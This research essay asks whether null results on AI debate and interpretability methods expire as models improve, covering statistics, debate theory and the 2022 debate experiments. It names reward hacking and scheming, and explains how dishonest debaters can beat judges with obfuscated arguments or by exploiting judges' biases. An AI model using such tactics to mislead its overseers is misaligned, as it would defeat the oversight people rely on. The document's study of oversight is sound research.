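# Do null results about AI oversight and interpretability expire as models improve?

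## What a null result says, and what capability has to do with it

AI safety researchers develop methods for supervising AI systems and for reading what happens inside them, and run experiments to test whether the methods help. Some of these experiments end in a null result, which means that the method made no detectable difference compared with a baseline. The baseline is an alternative that is simpler or uses fewer resources, and the method must beat it to show that it adds something. AI systems improve quickly, so the systems tested are often out of date by the time anyone cites the null result. Researchers then have to decide whether the result still counts against the method.

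One example is debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, who decides which answer is right or whether an answer is right. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that human judges gained nothing from reading an argument for each of two answers. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments and again found no benefit. Four years later, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reported that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

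The weakness of language models in 2022 cannot explain the null results in that year's two experiments, because freelance writers produced all the arguments. The 2026 success may also owe something to changes in the questions and the comparison. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments instead of short stories, and the baseline was the judges' own earlier answers instead of the answers of judges who saw no arguments. Human judges had also already succeeded with debate in 2025. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reported 70.1% accuracy on claims about COVID-19 after debate, against 60.0% when a single AI argued for one answer.

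### The methods and their vocabulary

Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a stronger AI system. These methods are needed most in training. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The reward comes from people's ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and from a model's verdicts in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), human labels are expensive and machine labels can be brittle. Scoring errors can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high reward by exploiting those errors instead of doing the task, and a supervisor who cannot follow the work will often miss this.

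Debate should help such a supervisor because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge is the person or weaker model that gives the verdict. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues to the judge for one answer, which may be wrong. Other designs use a critic, a model that examines another model's answer and tells the judge that it is right or what is wrong with it. Many debate experiments also have an information asymmetry, in which the debaters can see evidence, such as a source text, that the judge cannot. This stands in for the gap in ability between an advanced AI and the people supervising it.

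Measuring any of this requires someone who knows the right answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) centres on a research design called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task that the model does better than laypeople but worse than experts. Laypeople do the task with the model's help, and the researchers use expert judgment to see how well they did. In the paper's experiment, people questioned a chatbot in ordinary conversation, which worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well" on two hard question-answering tasks.

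Interpretability researchers instead study what happens inside the model. As a neural network processes an input, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property. To build a probe for falsehood, for example, a researcher collects the activations for many true and false statements, then fits a weight to each number in the list so that the weighted sum is high for false statements and low for true ones.

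A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such labels. It is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary of features. Its first half takes an activation x and computes a strength fᵢ for every feature in the dictionary, nearly all of them zero. Its second half multiplies each feature by its strength and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂. In a common version, training minimises

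‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where the first term measures how badly the reconstruction fits, the second grows with the total strength of the features in use, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and try to say what it stands for. Two newer tools produce words directly. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models, one turning an activation into text and the other rebuilding the activation from that text.

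### What the result reports

A null result is narrower than its usual summary, such as "debate does not help." It means that the experimenters detected no effect of a method under one protocol, on one task, against one baseline, with a given number of judgments and a given set of models.

The choice of baseline alone can produce a null. In the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues gave some workers the passage under a time limit, others the passage with quoted snippets, and a third group the passage, the snippets and the arguments. Workers were most accurate with the passage and snippets, and least accurate with the passage alone. If the experimenters had run only the first and third conditions, the arguments would have seemed to help, but the second condition showed that the gain came from the snippets.

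The set of models needs just as much care, because "the models were too weak" can refer to any of three roles. The helper is a debater, a critic, or a model that explains activations in words. The supervisor reaches a verdict or uses the explanation. The system under study is the one whose answers need checking or whose activations somebody wants to read.

The effect of more capability depends on which system gains it. A stronger helper seems to be an advantage: *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate as the debaters grew more skilled. However, a stronger system under study can be a disadvantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a study of four oversight games in which every protocol's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger. Results also depend on the supervisor. The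 debates that helped people in the experiment by Carro and colleagues gave mixed results when language models judged them.

In practice, a single upgrade can change two of the three. If a developer replaces a model and has the new one debate a copy of itself, the human judges get better helpers but a harder system to oversee, while their own ability stays the same. We can't tell from the upgrade alone whether oversight will get easier or harder. In interpretability, a linear probe has almost no capability of its own, so "stronger models" can refer only to the network it reads. With an activation oracle, the strength of the explaining model matters too.

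### Four ways to read a null

The simplest explanation for a null result is that the method does not work. Judges may be unable to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one, however good the debaters are, or a dictionary of features may leave out what the researcher needs to know. If so, tests with stronger models will also produce null results.

Alternatively, the method may work only above some level of capability. For example, a critic may be able to show a judge in one sentence that a program is faulty, but only if it is capable enough to find the bug. The null result would then be capability-indexed, meaning that it holds only for models about as capable as those tested. It would leave the effect with stronger models unknown and give no reason to expect the method to succeed with them. Anyone who does expect success has to say whether the helper, the supervisor or the system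 under study was not capable enough, and why more capability there would help.

The experiment may also have been too small to detect the effect, or badly designed. Bad design is easy to mistake for a capability limit, because a capable model can perform badly with poor prompts or without the tools it needs. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the choice of prompts and tools mattered much more on certain tasks than the version of the model.

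A null result may also come from the toy setting, a simplified task or small model that may lack features that matter in the real case. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need several turns, because the two sides in their single-turn experiment wrote independently and could not point out each other's errors. The two-turn experiment tested this idea, but the result was still null. If someone attributes a null result to a missing feature, adding the feature can test that explanation and may show it to be wrong.

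Several of these readings can be true at once. An experiment could be too small, use an artificial task, and have weak debaters, and the method it tests might still be worthless.

### How large an experiment has to be

Whether an experiment was too small is the easiest of these questions to check, since it takes only arithmetic. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%, and call a result significant at the 5% level if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. For two separate groups with true accuracies p₁ and p₂, Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the number of observations needed in each group as

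n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level in a two-sided test and 0.84 to 80% power. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time without a method and 70% of the time with it. The bracket comes to 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. Dividing by 0.1² gives 45, and multiplying by 2.8², or about 7.85, gives roughly 350 judgments per arm. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a reference table, puts the figure at 358. If the method lifts accuracy only to 65%, the requirement rises to about 1,470 per arm. The difference between the groups enters the formula squared, which is why, as Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, point out, halving the effect quadruples the sample.

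The same formula, turned round, gives the chance that an experiment of a fixed size will find the effect. With a baseline accuracy of 60%:

| True accuracy with the method | Judgments needed per arm for 80% power | Chance of detecting the gain with 100 per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | about 1,470 | about 11% |
| 70% | about 350 | about 32% |
| 80% | about 80 | about 89% |

An experiment with 100 judgments per arm would miss a real ten-point gain about two times in three. A gain of that size would matter a lot to anyone using the verdicts as a training signal.

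The calculation assumes that the judgments are independent. If 20 people each judge 18 questions, the experiment produces 360 judgments, but one person's judgments tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than 360 independent judgments would. Paired designs, which score the same judges or the same questions under both conditions, often need fewer observations. Their power also depends on how often the two conditions give the same outcome, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) explains.

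Card and colleagues examined statistical power across natural language processing and concluded that underpowered experiments were common. The most typical design for studies with human raters was too small to detect the modest differences between models that researchers often look for. Low power also tends to exaggerate positive results, because in a small experiment only a large observed difference reaches significance. When one small study finds no effect and a later small study finds one, both may have been measuring the same modest effect, and their results may differ only by luck.

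Calculating power afterwards from the observed result adds almost nothing to the p-value already reported, as Gan notes. A confidence interval is more useful. If judges score 65% in both arms with 100 judgments in each, the observed difference is zero, but the 95% interval runs from about 13 points worse to 13 points better, so a ten-point benefit remains compatible with the data. With 1,470 judgments per arm, the interval shrinks to about 3.5 points either way, which excludes a ten-point benefit.

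Researchers can also test directly whether an effect is negligible. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* recommends equivalence testing, in which researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter in practice and check whether the data rule out an effect that large. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, adds Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and its alternative. Repeating a small experiment is no substitute for these methods, because two non-significant results in a row do not establish the absence of an effect. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) warn in *Replication of null results* that small enough samples will nearly always produce such results.

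### Old failures cited as present limits

Even a large, careful experiment directly measures only the models it used. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, argued that NLP researchers were forgetting this. He used "underclaiming" for scholarly claims that imply the best current systems are significantly less capable than they are. The Association for Computational Linguistics published the paper in its conference proceedings in May 2022.

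His leading example is a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who used a simple algorithm to add text to the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The additions fooled many of the best systems of the day but not people. The strongest system in the study scored 81 on the original questions, and 39 and 50 on the two altered sets. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 and 77 on those sets, roughly halving the errors. Later papers kept citing the 2017 result, often with no mention of which models had failed. An award-winning 2020 paper cited it to support a statement about "current deep learning systems".

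A milder form of the problem affects research on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Bowman sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, five covered only BERT, and the median lag between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years. The choice of model could matter a great deal. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model that researchers could examine with much the same tools, scored 96%.

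Two further examples have less to do with age. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn meaning. Bowman accepted the argument under some definitions of meaning, but objected that later authors cited it as a finding about how well models perform. He also criticised the use of scores from adversarially collected test sets, which people build by writing questions and keeping those that a particular model gets wrong. That model scores zero by construction, and similar models will do badly whatever their general ability.

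As a remedy, Bowman proposed that anyone describing a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the state of the art, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or one like it. He deliberately proposed no matching rule for successes, reasoning that researchers tend to repeat a success with each new generation of models but seldom repeat a failure. Null results about oversight methods are open to the same neglect, since few people have a reason to rerun a method that did nothing. Bowman also co-authored both 2022 debate experiments, the first of which included a warning that its negative result "may be specific to the chosen task set-up".

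Bowman's argument applies only partly to methods. Most of his examples concern what a model can do, and a better model can usually do more, but a method for overseeing a model may face a harder job as the model improves. Bowman also did not think that progress would fix every failure. He saw no reason to believe that larger scale would satisfactorily resolve the social biases of language models.

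Bowman attributed underclaiming largely to well-meant resistance to hype. When he posted a draft on an online forum, one reader agreed with his criticism of particular papers but doubted this diagnosis, since academics underclaim in many fields that have no hype to resist. The reader pointed instead to ordinary incentives: authors benefit from making existing systems look bad, because their own new method then looks like a bigger improvement, and from presenting their work as the answer to an unsolved problem. Careless citation explains the rest, and even retracted papers continue to be cited. Some of the papers Bowman criticised had cited an old failure to introduce a system that was supposed to overcome it, which doesn't look like an attempt to play down the technology.

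Another reader gave a new example. Delphi's developers had reported 91% accuracy for their model of ethical judgments, against 52%, or chance, for the general-purpose model GPT-3. With a better prompt and a few examples, GPT-3 reached about 84%. Bowman largely accepted the criticism. He replied that an earlier draft had discussed such motives, and that he had chosen the kinder explanation partly to avoid losing the readers he was criticising. He added that a growing share of NLP work analyses existing models instead of building new ones, so the incentive to understate a competitor's performance applies less clearly there. The reader's explanation seems to fit the papers they discussed better. It also gives a reason to check who ran a comparison, because an author promoting a rival method has little to gain from tuning the old one well.

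The lag Bowman described has since grown. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers evaluating language models, published from 2022 to early 2026 in fields such as medicine, law and coding. At the time of testing, the median paper's best model trailed the strongest publicly available one by about 10 points on a capability index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. That is somewhat more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was widening by about 4 points a year. Most of the papers do not state when the testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that give a date and tested models with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points. They also estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. They caution that "distance from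 the frontier is not distance from truth", and they reran none of the evaluations, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures would recur with a current model.

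## Theoretical reasons why a method might need strong models

Researchers cannot rerun an old experiment with models that do not exist yet, but they can use theory to judge whether there is reason to expect a different result. Some arguments imply that a method will do little until models reach a certain level of capability and will then begin to work, while others imply that it will fail however capable models become.

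### The 2018 debate theorem

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as an oversight method. In its zero-sum game, the debaters take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues regarded as an empirical matter.

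To see how much debate could achieve in principle, they replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a program can answer only the questions in a class called P. If an agent may hand it evidence to check, it can also settle questions in NP, such as whether three colours are enough for a map on which no neighbours may match. An opponent extends its reach further. Alice makes a claim x, Bob looks for a rebuttal y, and Alice should win if she has a claim that survives every possible rebuttal. For a question q and a judge H, the condition is

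∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then every problem in PSPACE provably has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues used the counting of prime numbers to illustrate how little work the judge has to do. Suppose Alice claims 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also give a figure for each half, say 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Only 10 primes lie above 50, so Bob disputes that half, and Alice has to split it again. After at most seven splits they reach a single number, such as 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Alice loses. If the limit were a 300-digit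 number, about 1,000 splits would be enough.

Bob must pick the false half every time, because Alice can defend a true one to the end. If he picks correctly with probability p at each split, he catches the lie over seven splits with probability p⁷, which is 8% for p = 0.7, 48% for 0.9 and 93% for 0.99. Over 1,000 splits, his chance is almost zero for p = 0.99 and about 90% for 0.9999. A debater's skill at each step can therefore improve for a long time with almost no effect on the verdicts before a little more skill changes them sharply. Real debaters may be able to recover from a bad choice, which would make the change more gradual.

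Weak debaters therefore barely test a theorem about optimal play. A beginner can lose a game of Go from a winning position, so the loss doesn't show that the position was bad. Irving and colleagues' own experiment came much closer to the theorem's conditions. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, each claimed that it showed a particular digit, and they took turns revealing pixels to a simple image classifier that acted as judge. A search program with full access to the judge chose each move by trying 10,000 continuations. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% after a six-pixel debate. The game was easy in one important respect, because players could not lie about a pixel. Accuracy also depended on the rules. With equally strong search, it dropped to 74.4% when the dishonest player did not have to commit to a false digit in advance.

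Stronger models would still leave a gap between the theorem and practice, and Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as "analogies only". In the theorem, the judge can be designed for the problem and never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues expected debate to work with judges above some threshold of ability, but did not know whether people were above it. Real debaters will also play imperfectly, and Irving and colleagues called their hope that such debaters would still be honest "far from a solid argument". The debaters also need to be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the other cannot refute.

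No real debater plays optimally, so an advocate of debate could use that to excuse any failure. Later researchers tried to avoid this problem by using human experts as stand-ins for highly capable systems. According to *Writeup*, a progress report on that work, a negative result could consist of a question and a dishonest strategy that reliably wins. Such a strategy would be a problem for debate even if every language model at the time were weak.

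### A small model of critique

Simple arithmetic shows that a threshold can also appear when the players are far from perfect. Suppose each question has two possible answers. A judge working alone is right with probability j, and a critic is right with probability q. The judge follows the critic with probability r when the critic is right and s when the critic is wrong, and otherwise uses its own independent judgment.

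The critic changes the outcome in only two situations. It rescues a judge who would have been wrong with probability q·r·(1 − j), and it misleads a judge who would have been right with probability (1 − q)·s·j. The gain in accuracy is the difference:

gain = q·r·(1 − j) − (1 − q)·s·j

For a judge who is right 60% of the time alone:

| Critic's accuracy (q) | Judge follows a right critic (r) | Judge follows a wrong critic (s) | Gain |
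|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.096 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.188 |

A judge who cannot tell good criticism from bad follows both equally often, so r equals s and the gain becomes r(q − j). Such a judge benefits only if the critic is more accurate than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured this gap in accuracy. A judge who follows good criticism more often than bad can benefit from a less accurate critic. With r = 0.7 and s = 0.3, any critic who is right more than about 39% of the time improves the accuracy of a judge who is right 60% of the time.

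An experimenter who tested only q = 0.6 and r = s = 0.5 would correctly find no gain. That result would not be evidence for or against a ten-point gain from a critic with q = 0.8, which the experiment did not test. The gain is also zero when the judge ignores the critic, so that r = s = 0, and in that case even a perfect critic would change nothing. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to record how often the critic is right, and how often the judge follows it when it is right and when it is wrong. The experimenter could then use these figures to predict how much a better critic would help, and others could check that prediction.

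A method's improvement can be hard to detect. With r = s = 0.5, raising the critic's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.65 adds only 2.5 points, and an experiment would need about 6,000 judgments per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Several generations of models could each produce a null result while the true effect grew.

A more capable helper is not always right more often. In a typical consultancy experiment, the experimenter makes the consultant argue for the right answer half the time, so q stays at 0.5 however capable the consultant is. With r = s = 0.5, the judge loses five points by listening. If the consultant were persuasive enough to raise both r and s to 0.9, the judge would lose nine points. Such a consultant can be useful only if r and s differ.

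The independence assumption may overstate the value of discernment, because two language models trained on similar text may fail on the same questions. If the critic and the judge are both right 60% of the time and fail on exactly the same questions, the critic is never right where the judge is wrong, so the gain of 0.096 from better discernment disappears. If the critic is right 80% of the time and errs only where the judge also errs, the combined gain falls from 0.188 to 0.14. For a judge with r = s, the overlap makes no difference.

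The model also assumes that the judge recognises good criticism equally well on every question, but the judge may do so mainly on questions it would have got right anyway. Suppose that on those questions it follows a right critic 90% of the time and a wrong critic 20% of the time, while on the rest it follows them 40% and 45% of the time. The averages are still 0.7 and 0.3, but the gain is only 0.048, half of what the formula gives. Experimenters should therefore measure how often the judge accepts correct criticism on questions it would get wrong without the critic.

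### Olah's curve

One argument for expecting better interpretability results later concerns the network being studied, not the model helping to study it. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes a conjecture by Olah, who was then leading an interpretability team at OpenAI, that models become harder, then easier, then harder again to understand as they grow more powerful. Hubinger warned that the post gave his own interpretation and not necessarily what Olah believed.

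Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to interpret because each coefficient has a plain meaning. Olah thought somewhat larger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and rely on confused versions instead. More capacity should make the concepts clearer. At around human level, he expected models to start using concepts that were still clear-cut but alien to people, which would make the models harder to interpret again. Hubinger thought this second decline might come from relying on a human overseer without AI assistance, and that with assistance, interpretability might level off or continue to improve.

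If the conjecture is right, a null result from a small network is weak evidence about a larger one, because the small network may be in the first dip. Likewise, a method that works on models near human level could stop working on stronger ones.

Almost any single result would fit a curve that falls, rises and falls again. The post makes only one comparison between neural networks, reporting that the image classifier InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than an earlier one, AlexNet. InceptionV1 is more accurate, but it also has a different design and only about a twelfth as many parameters, so the comparison cannot show that size made its concepts clearer.

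A better test would use networks of increasing size with the same design and training data. People would study an explanation of each network's internals and then predict its behaviour on new inputs. If their accuracy fell steadily from the smallest networks to those near human level, the predicted rise would be wrong. Olah's explanation, that confused concepts come from a lack of capacity, can also be tested. The concepts should become clearer when researchers enlarge a network without changing its task, or give a small network an easier task. If they became clearer in neither case, there would be little reason left to expect the rise. The final decline is harder to test because a model can exceed people at one task and trail them at another, so anyone who blames a failure on alien concepts should have defined "human level" for the task beforehand.

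### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated argument, a long case for a false conclusion that contains an error neither debater can locate. Stronger debaters may not solve this problem. Barnes and Christiano had run debates between people, many about physics, and found a series of dishonest tactics. They dealt with several by changing the rules. For example, to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording, they let an opponent question a copy of the debater who had made a statement, without telling the copy how the debate had continued. They had no fix for obfuscated arguments.

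Their simplest example asks whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater applies a test showing that it does and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could tell which one for every X could factor the number. The honest debater can therefore say only that there is an error somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof, and a judge who checks a few steps of either argument will probably find nothing wrong.

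Alice's false count of the primes had the same structure, and Bob could expose it because he knew the true count for each half. No real debater could know those counts if the range ran up to a 300-digit number. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect the RSA example to cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn that failing to find a factor proves very little. Dishonest physics arguments were harder to dismiss, because honest ones were also long and fragile. Two honest arguments had about 30 steps each with less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side. Dishonest arguments were easy to produce. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if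 the answer is wrong, argues for that claim, and repeats. Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has a set of false premises to argue from.

More capable models need not make debate more reliable, because capability helps the debater hiding an error as well as the one looking for it. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, checking ten steps at random finds the error 1% of the time. A model that can check 100 steps finds it 10% of the time, but an equally capable opponent can write an argument with 10,000 steps, which brings the chance back to 1%. Barnes and Christiano argued that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust the debate's conclusions only for problems in MA, the class for which one party can write out a proof that a checker, using random numbers, can verify in polynomial time. This means debate cannot reliably establish more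 than the debaters could check in full.

Greater capability could even make the problem worse. An expert often knows an answer through concepts and experience that are hard to turn into steps a layperson can verify. A stronger model may have more of this knowledge but be no better at finding an error in an argument that avoids the model's own concepts.

Debate could still work on some questions despite this problem. Barnes and Christiano accepted that a judge could trust an argument that is short enough to check, or one that stays correct unless it has many flaws. A stronger model might also have concepts that match the structure of an argument and lead it to the error. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no short or robust justification. Their evidence came from human debaters, so the weakness of 2020 language models cannot explain it.

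### Two repairs and their assumptions

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, a family of protocols in which the honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power. One debater writes out the computation behind an answer, the other repeats it and points to a wrong step, and the judge checks that step. The honest debater needs to do only a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest opponent with far more computing power.

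The protocol assumes that the debaters can write out the whole computation in steps a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible even when the number of steps is polynomial in the question's length. If the number grew as the hundredth power of that length, a ten-symbol question would require 10¹⁰⁰ steps, although the AI's own route to the answer might be short. A stronger model could write out more steps, but never that many. The debaters would have to break the problem into parts and explore only some of them, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

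*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) deals with the problem through a form of debate in which nobody has to find the error. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick one of these estimates and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

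Suppose the prover offers an argument with 100 steps and one error that nobody can locate. The estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being true. The prover can't locate the error, so she has no good reason to dispute any particular estimate. If the judge treats the steps as independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which is too low to accept the conclusion.

Honest provers could have the same problem, so the guarantee that they can win depends on an assumption called stability, which requires that the conclusion not change much when the estimates change slightly. A chain of 1,000 true steps is not stable. If the estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance instead of 100%, the probability for the whole chain again falls to about 37%, and the prover may be unable to show that such small differences are mistakes. She needs an argument with enough independent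 support to survive small errors. The protocol therefore protects the judge from obfuscated falsehoods but cannot establish some truths for which only fragile arguments exist. A more capable prover might find a robust argument that a weaker one missed, but greater capability cannot help if no such argument exists. Researchers have begun training models to test a separate question, whether they can learn the two roles.

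### Systematic errors by the judge

Both protocols rely on a person to answer the final, simple question correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as one of several separate requirements, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments and a guarantee that training explores the possible strategies well enough. A developer can manage random mistakes by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because people make them in the same direction every time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* partly addresses them through the design of the protocol.

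Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards claims the judge gets wrong. Even if the judge is right about 99 claims in every 100, a debater who can choose where the argument ends may reach the remaining claim every time. The judge's average accuracy is then a poor guide to the outcome, and a stronger debater is more dangerous because it is better at finding that claim. The opponent can object, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it.

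Stronger debaters could also make judges less biased. Irving and colleagues expected optimal debaters to try to influence the judge's biases, which would help if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 corrected far more of the human judges' beliefs than they reversed. Those debaters argued for fixed positions, and nobody had trained them to beat a particular judge. The result therefore describes average performance, not the worst case that worries Voudouris.

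Voudouris proposes a jury as a remedy, which helps only if the jurors' errors are not strongly correlated. If nine independent jurors are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But on a question where a shared bias leaves each juror right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time, even if they vote independently.

Carro and colleagues found a similar danger when language models discussed their verdicts in panels of seven. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and switched to a correct answer 8.6% of the time. In diverse panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The diverse panels varied both the models and their assigned personas, so it is unclear which helped. The debaters were unchanged, so the improvement came from the choice of judges.

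Voudouris and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgment, contested values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise. AI assistance might ease the shortages of attention and expertise, but it's harder to see how a more capable debater would settle a disagreement about values.

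### Correlated evidence

Oversight can also fail when the judge assesses each piece of evidence correctly but combines the pieces badly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do the research meant to show that the next generation of agents is safe. Someone then has to combine the findings into a probability that the new agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If ten reassuring papers all rely on the same theory of how models behave, a mistake in that theory can undermine all of them.

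Ten independent findings that each double the odds of safety raise even odds to 1,024 to 1, a probability of more than 99.9%. If the ten findings are one finding in different forms, the odds rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%.

Debate handles deductive arguments well because a conclusion follows if every step holds. Probabilities that depend on one another are harder to combine. In 2018, Irving and colleagues thought debate could handle several lines of evidence that combine by something as simple as addition, but they were unsure about other cases. Correlation also threatens the stability that prover-estimator debate requires, because extra lines of evidence add little protection if they share a flaw. A short independent note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, gives an explicit example. The example does not contradict the underlying theorem, which is correct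 under its own assumptions.

Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make the problem worse. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make related mistakes, and they can produce more papers than people can review carefully. Training them on human approval also removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. A more capable research agent could therefore produce a safety assessment that is more convincing but no more accurate.

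They conclude that existing protocols do not handle correlated evidence adequately, but leave open whether another protocol could. Breaking up a problem remains useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. They suggest having one agent condense a body of research into a few new studies, then scoring those studies by how well a second agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. They also propose testing agents on sets of correlated events with known outcomes. If more capable agents combined that evidence more accurately, correlation would look less like a permanent obstacle to oversight, at least where somebody can check the answers.

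## Successive debate studies from 2022 to 2024

In theory, debate might work only when the debaters are strong enough, and the early experiments seem to fit that pattern. Human judges gained nothing from debate in two 2022 studies. They did better with debate in 2023, when the debaters were skilled people, and again in 2024, when the debaters were language models. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study, told Quanta Magazine that the 2024 researchers "basically got the models to be good enough at debating" to see results.

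Better models can explain only part of the change in results, since people wrote the 2022 arguments. The studies also differed in how long the debates ran, what the judges could read and what the researchers compared debate with. Some of these differences explain the change at least as well as debating skill does.

All the studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of several thousand words, mostly science-fiction stories. The researchers kept the right answer and one wrong answer for each question.

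### Two null results with human writers

For the single-turn experiment of April 2022, Parrish and colleagues chose 14 freelance writers from 112 applicants. The writers argued for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters and added one to three extracts from the story. Each time a judge accepted their answer, they earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong. The researchers recruited 194 judges on a crowdwork site and gave them 90 seconds with the whole story, the extracts and the arguments.

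On about half of the questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts added, and 71.7% with both the extracts and the arguments added. On the other questions, the researchers had used slightly different rules to choose the incorrect answer option, and adding the arguments lowered accuracy by 2.8 or 4.6 points.

The experiment was large enough for its result to be evidence against a large benefit from the arguments. The released data cover 1,472 questions, and three people judged each question in each condition, for about 4,400 judgments per condition. If the judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would extend about two percentage points either side of the observed difference. They were not fully independent, but even an interval three times as wide would exclude a ten-point benefit.

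For the two-turn experiment that October, Parrish and colleagues hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments. They kept the best 16 of 32 trial judges, who had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. When the incentive to abstain was weak, judges who saw the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% for those who saw only the story and extracts. With a stronger incentive, judges gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one in both conditions. The degrees of freedom in the statistical test imply that it compared only about 13 judges, so this null result is weaker evidence against a modest benefit.

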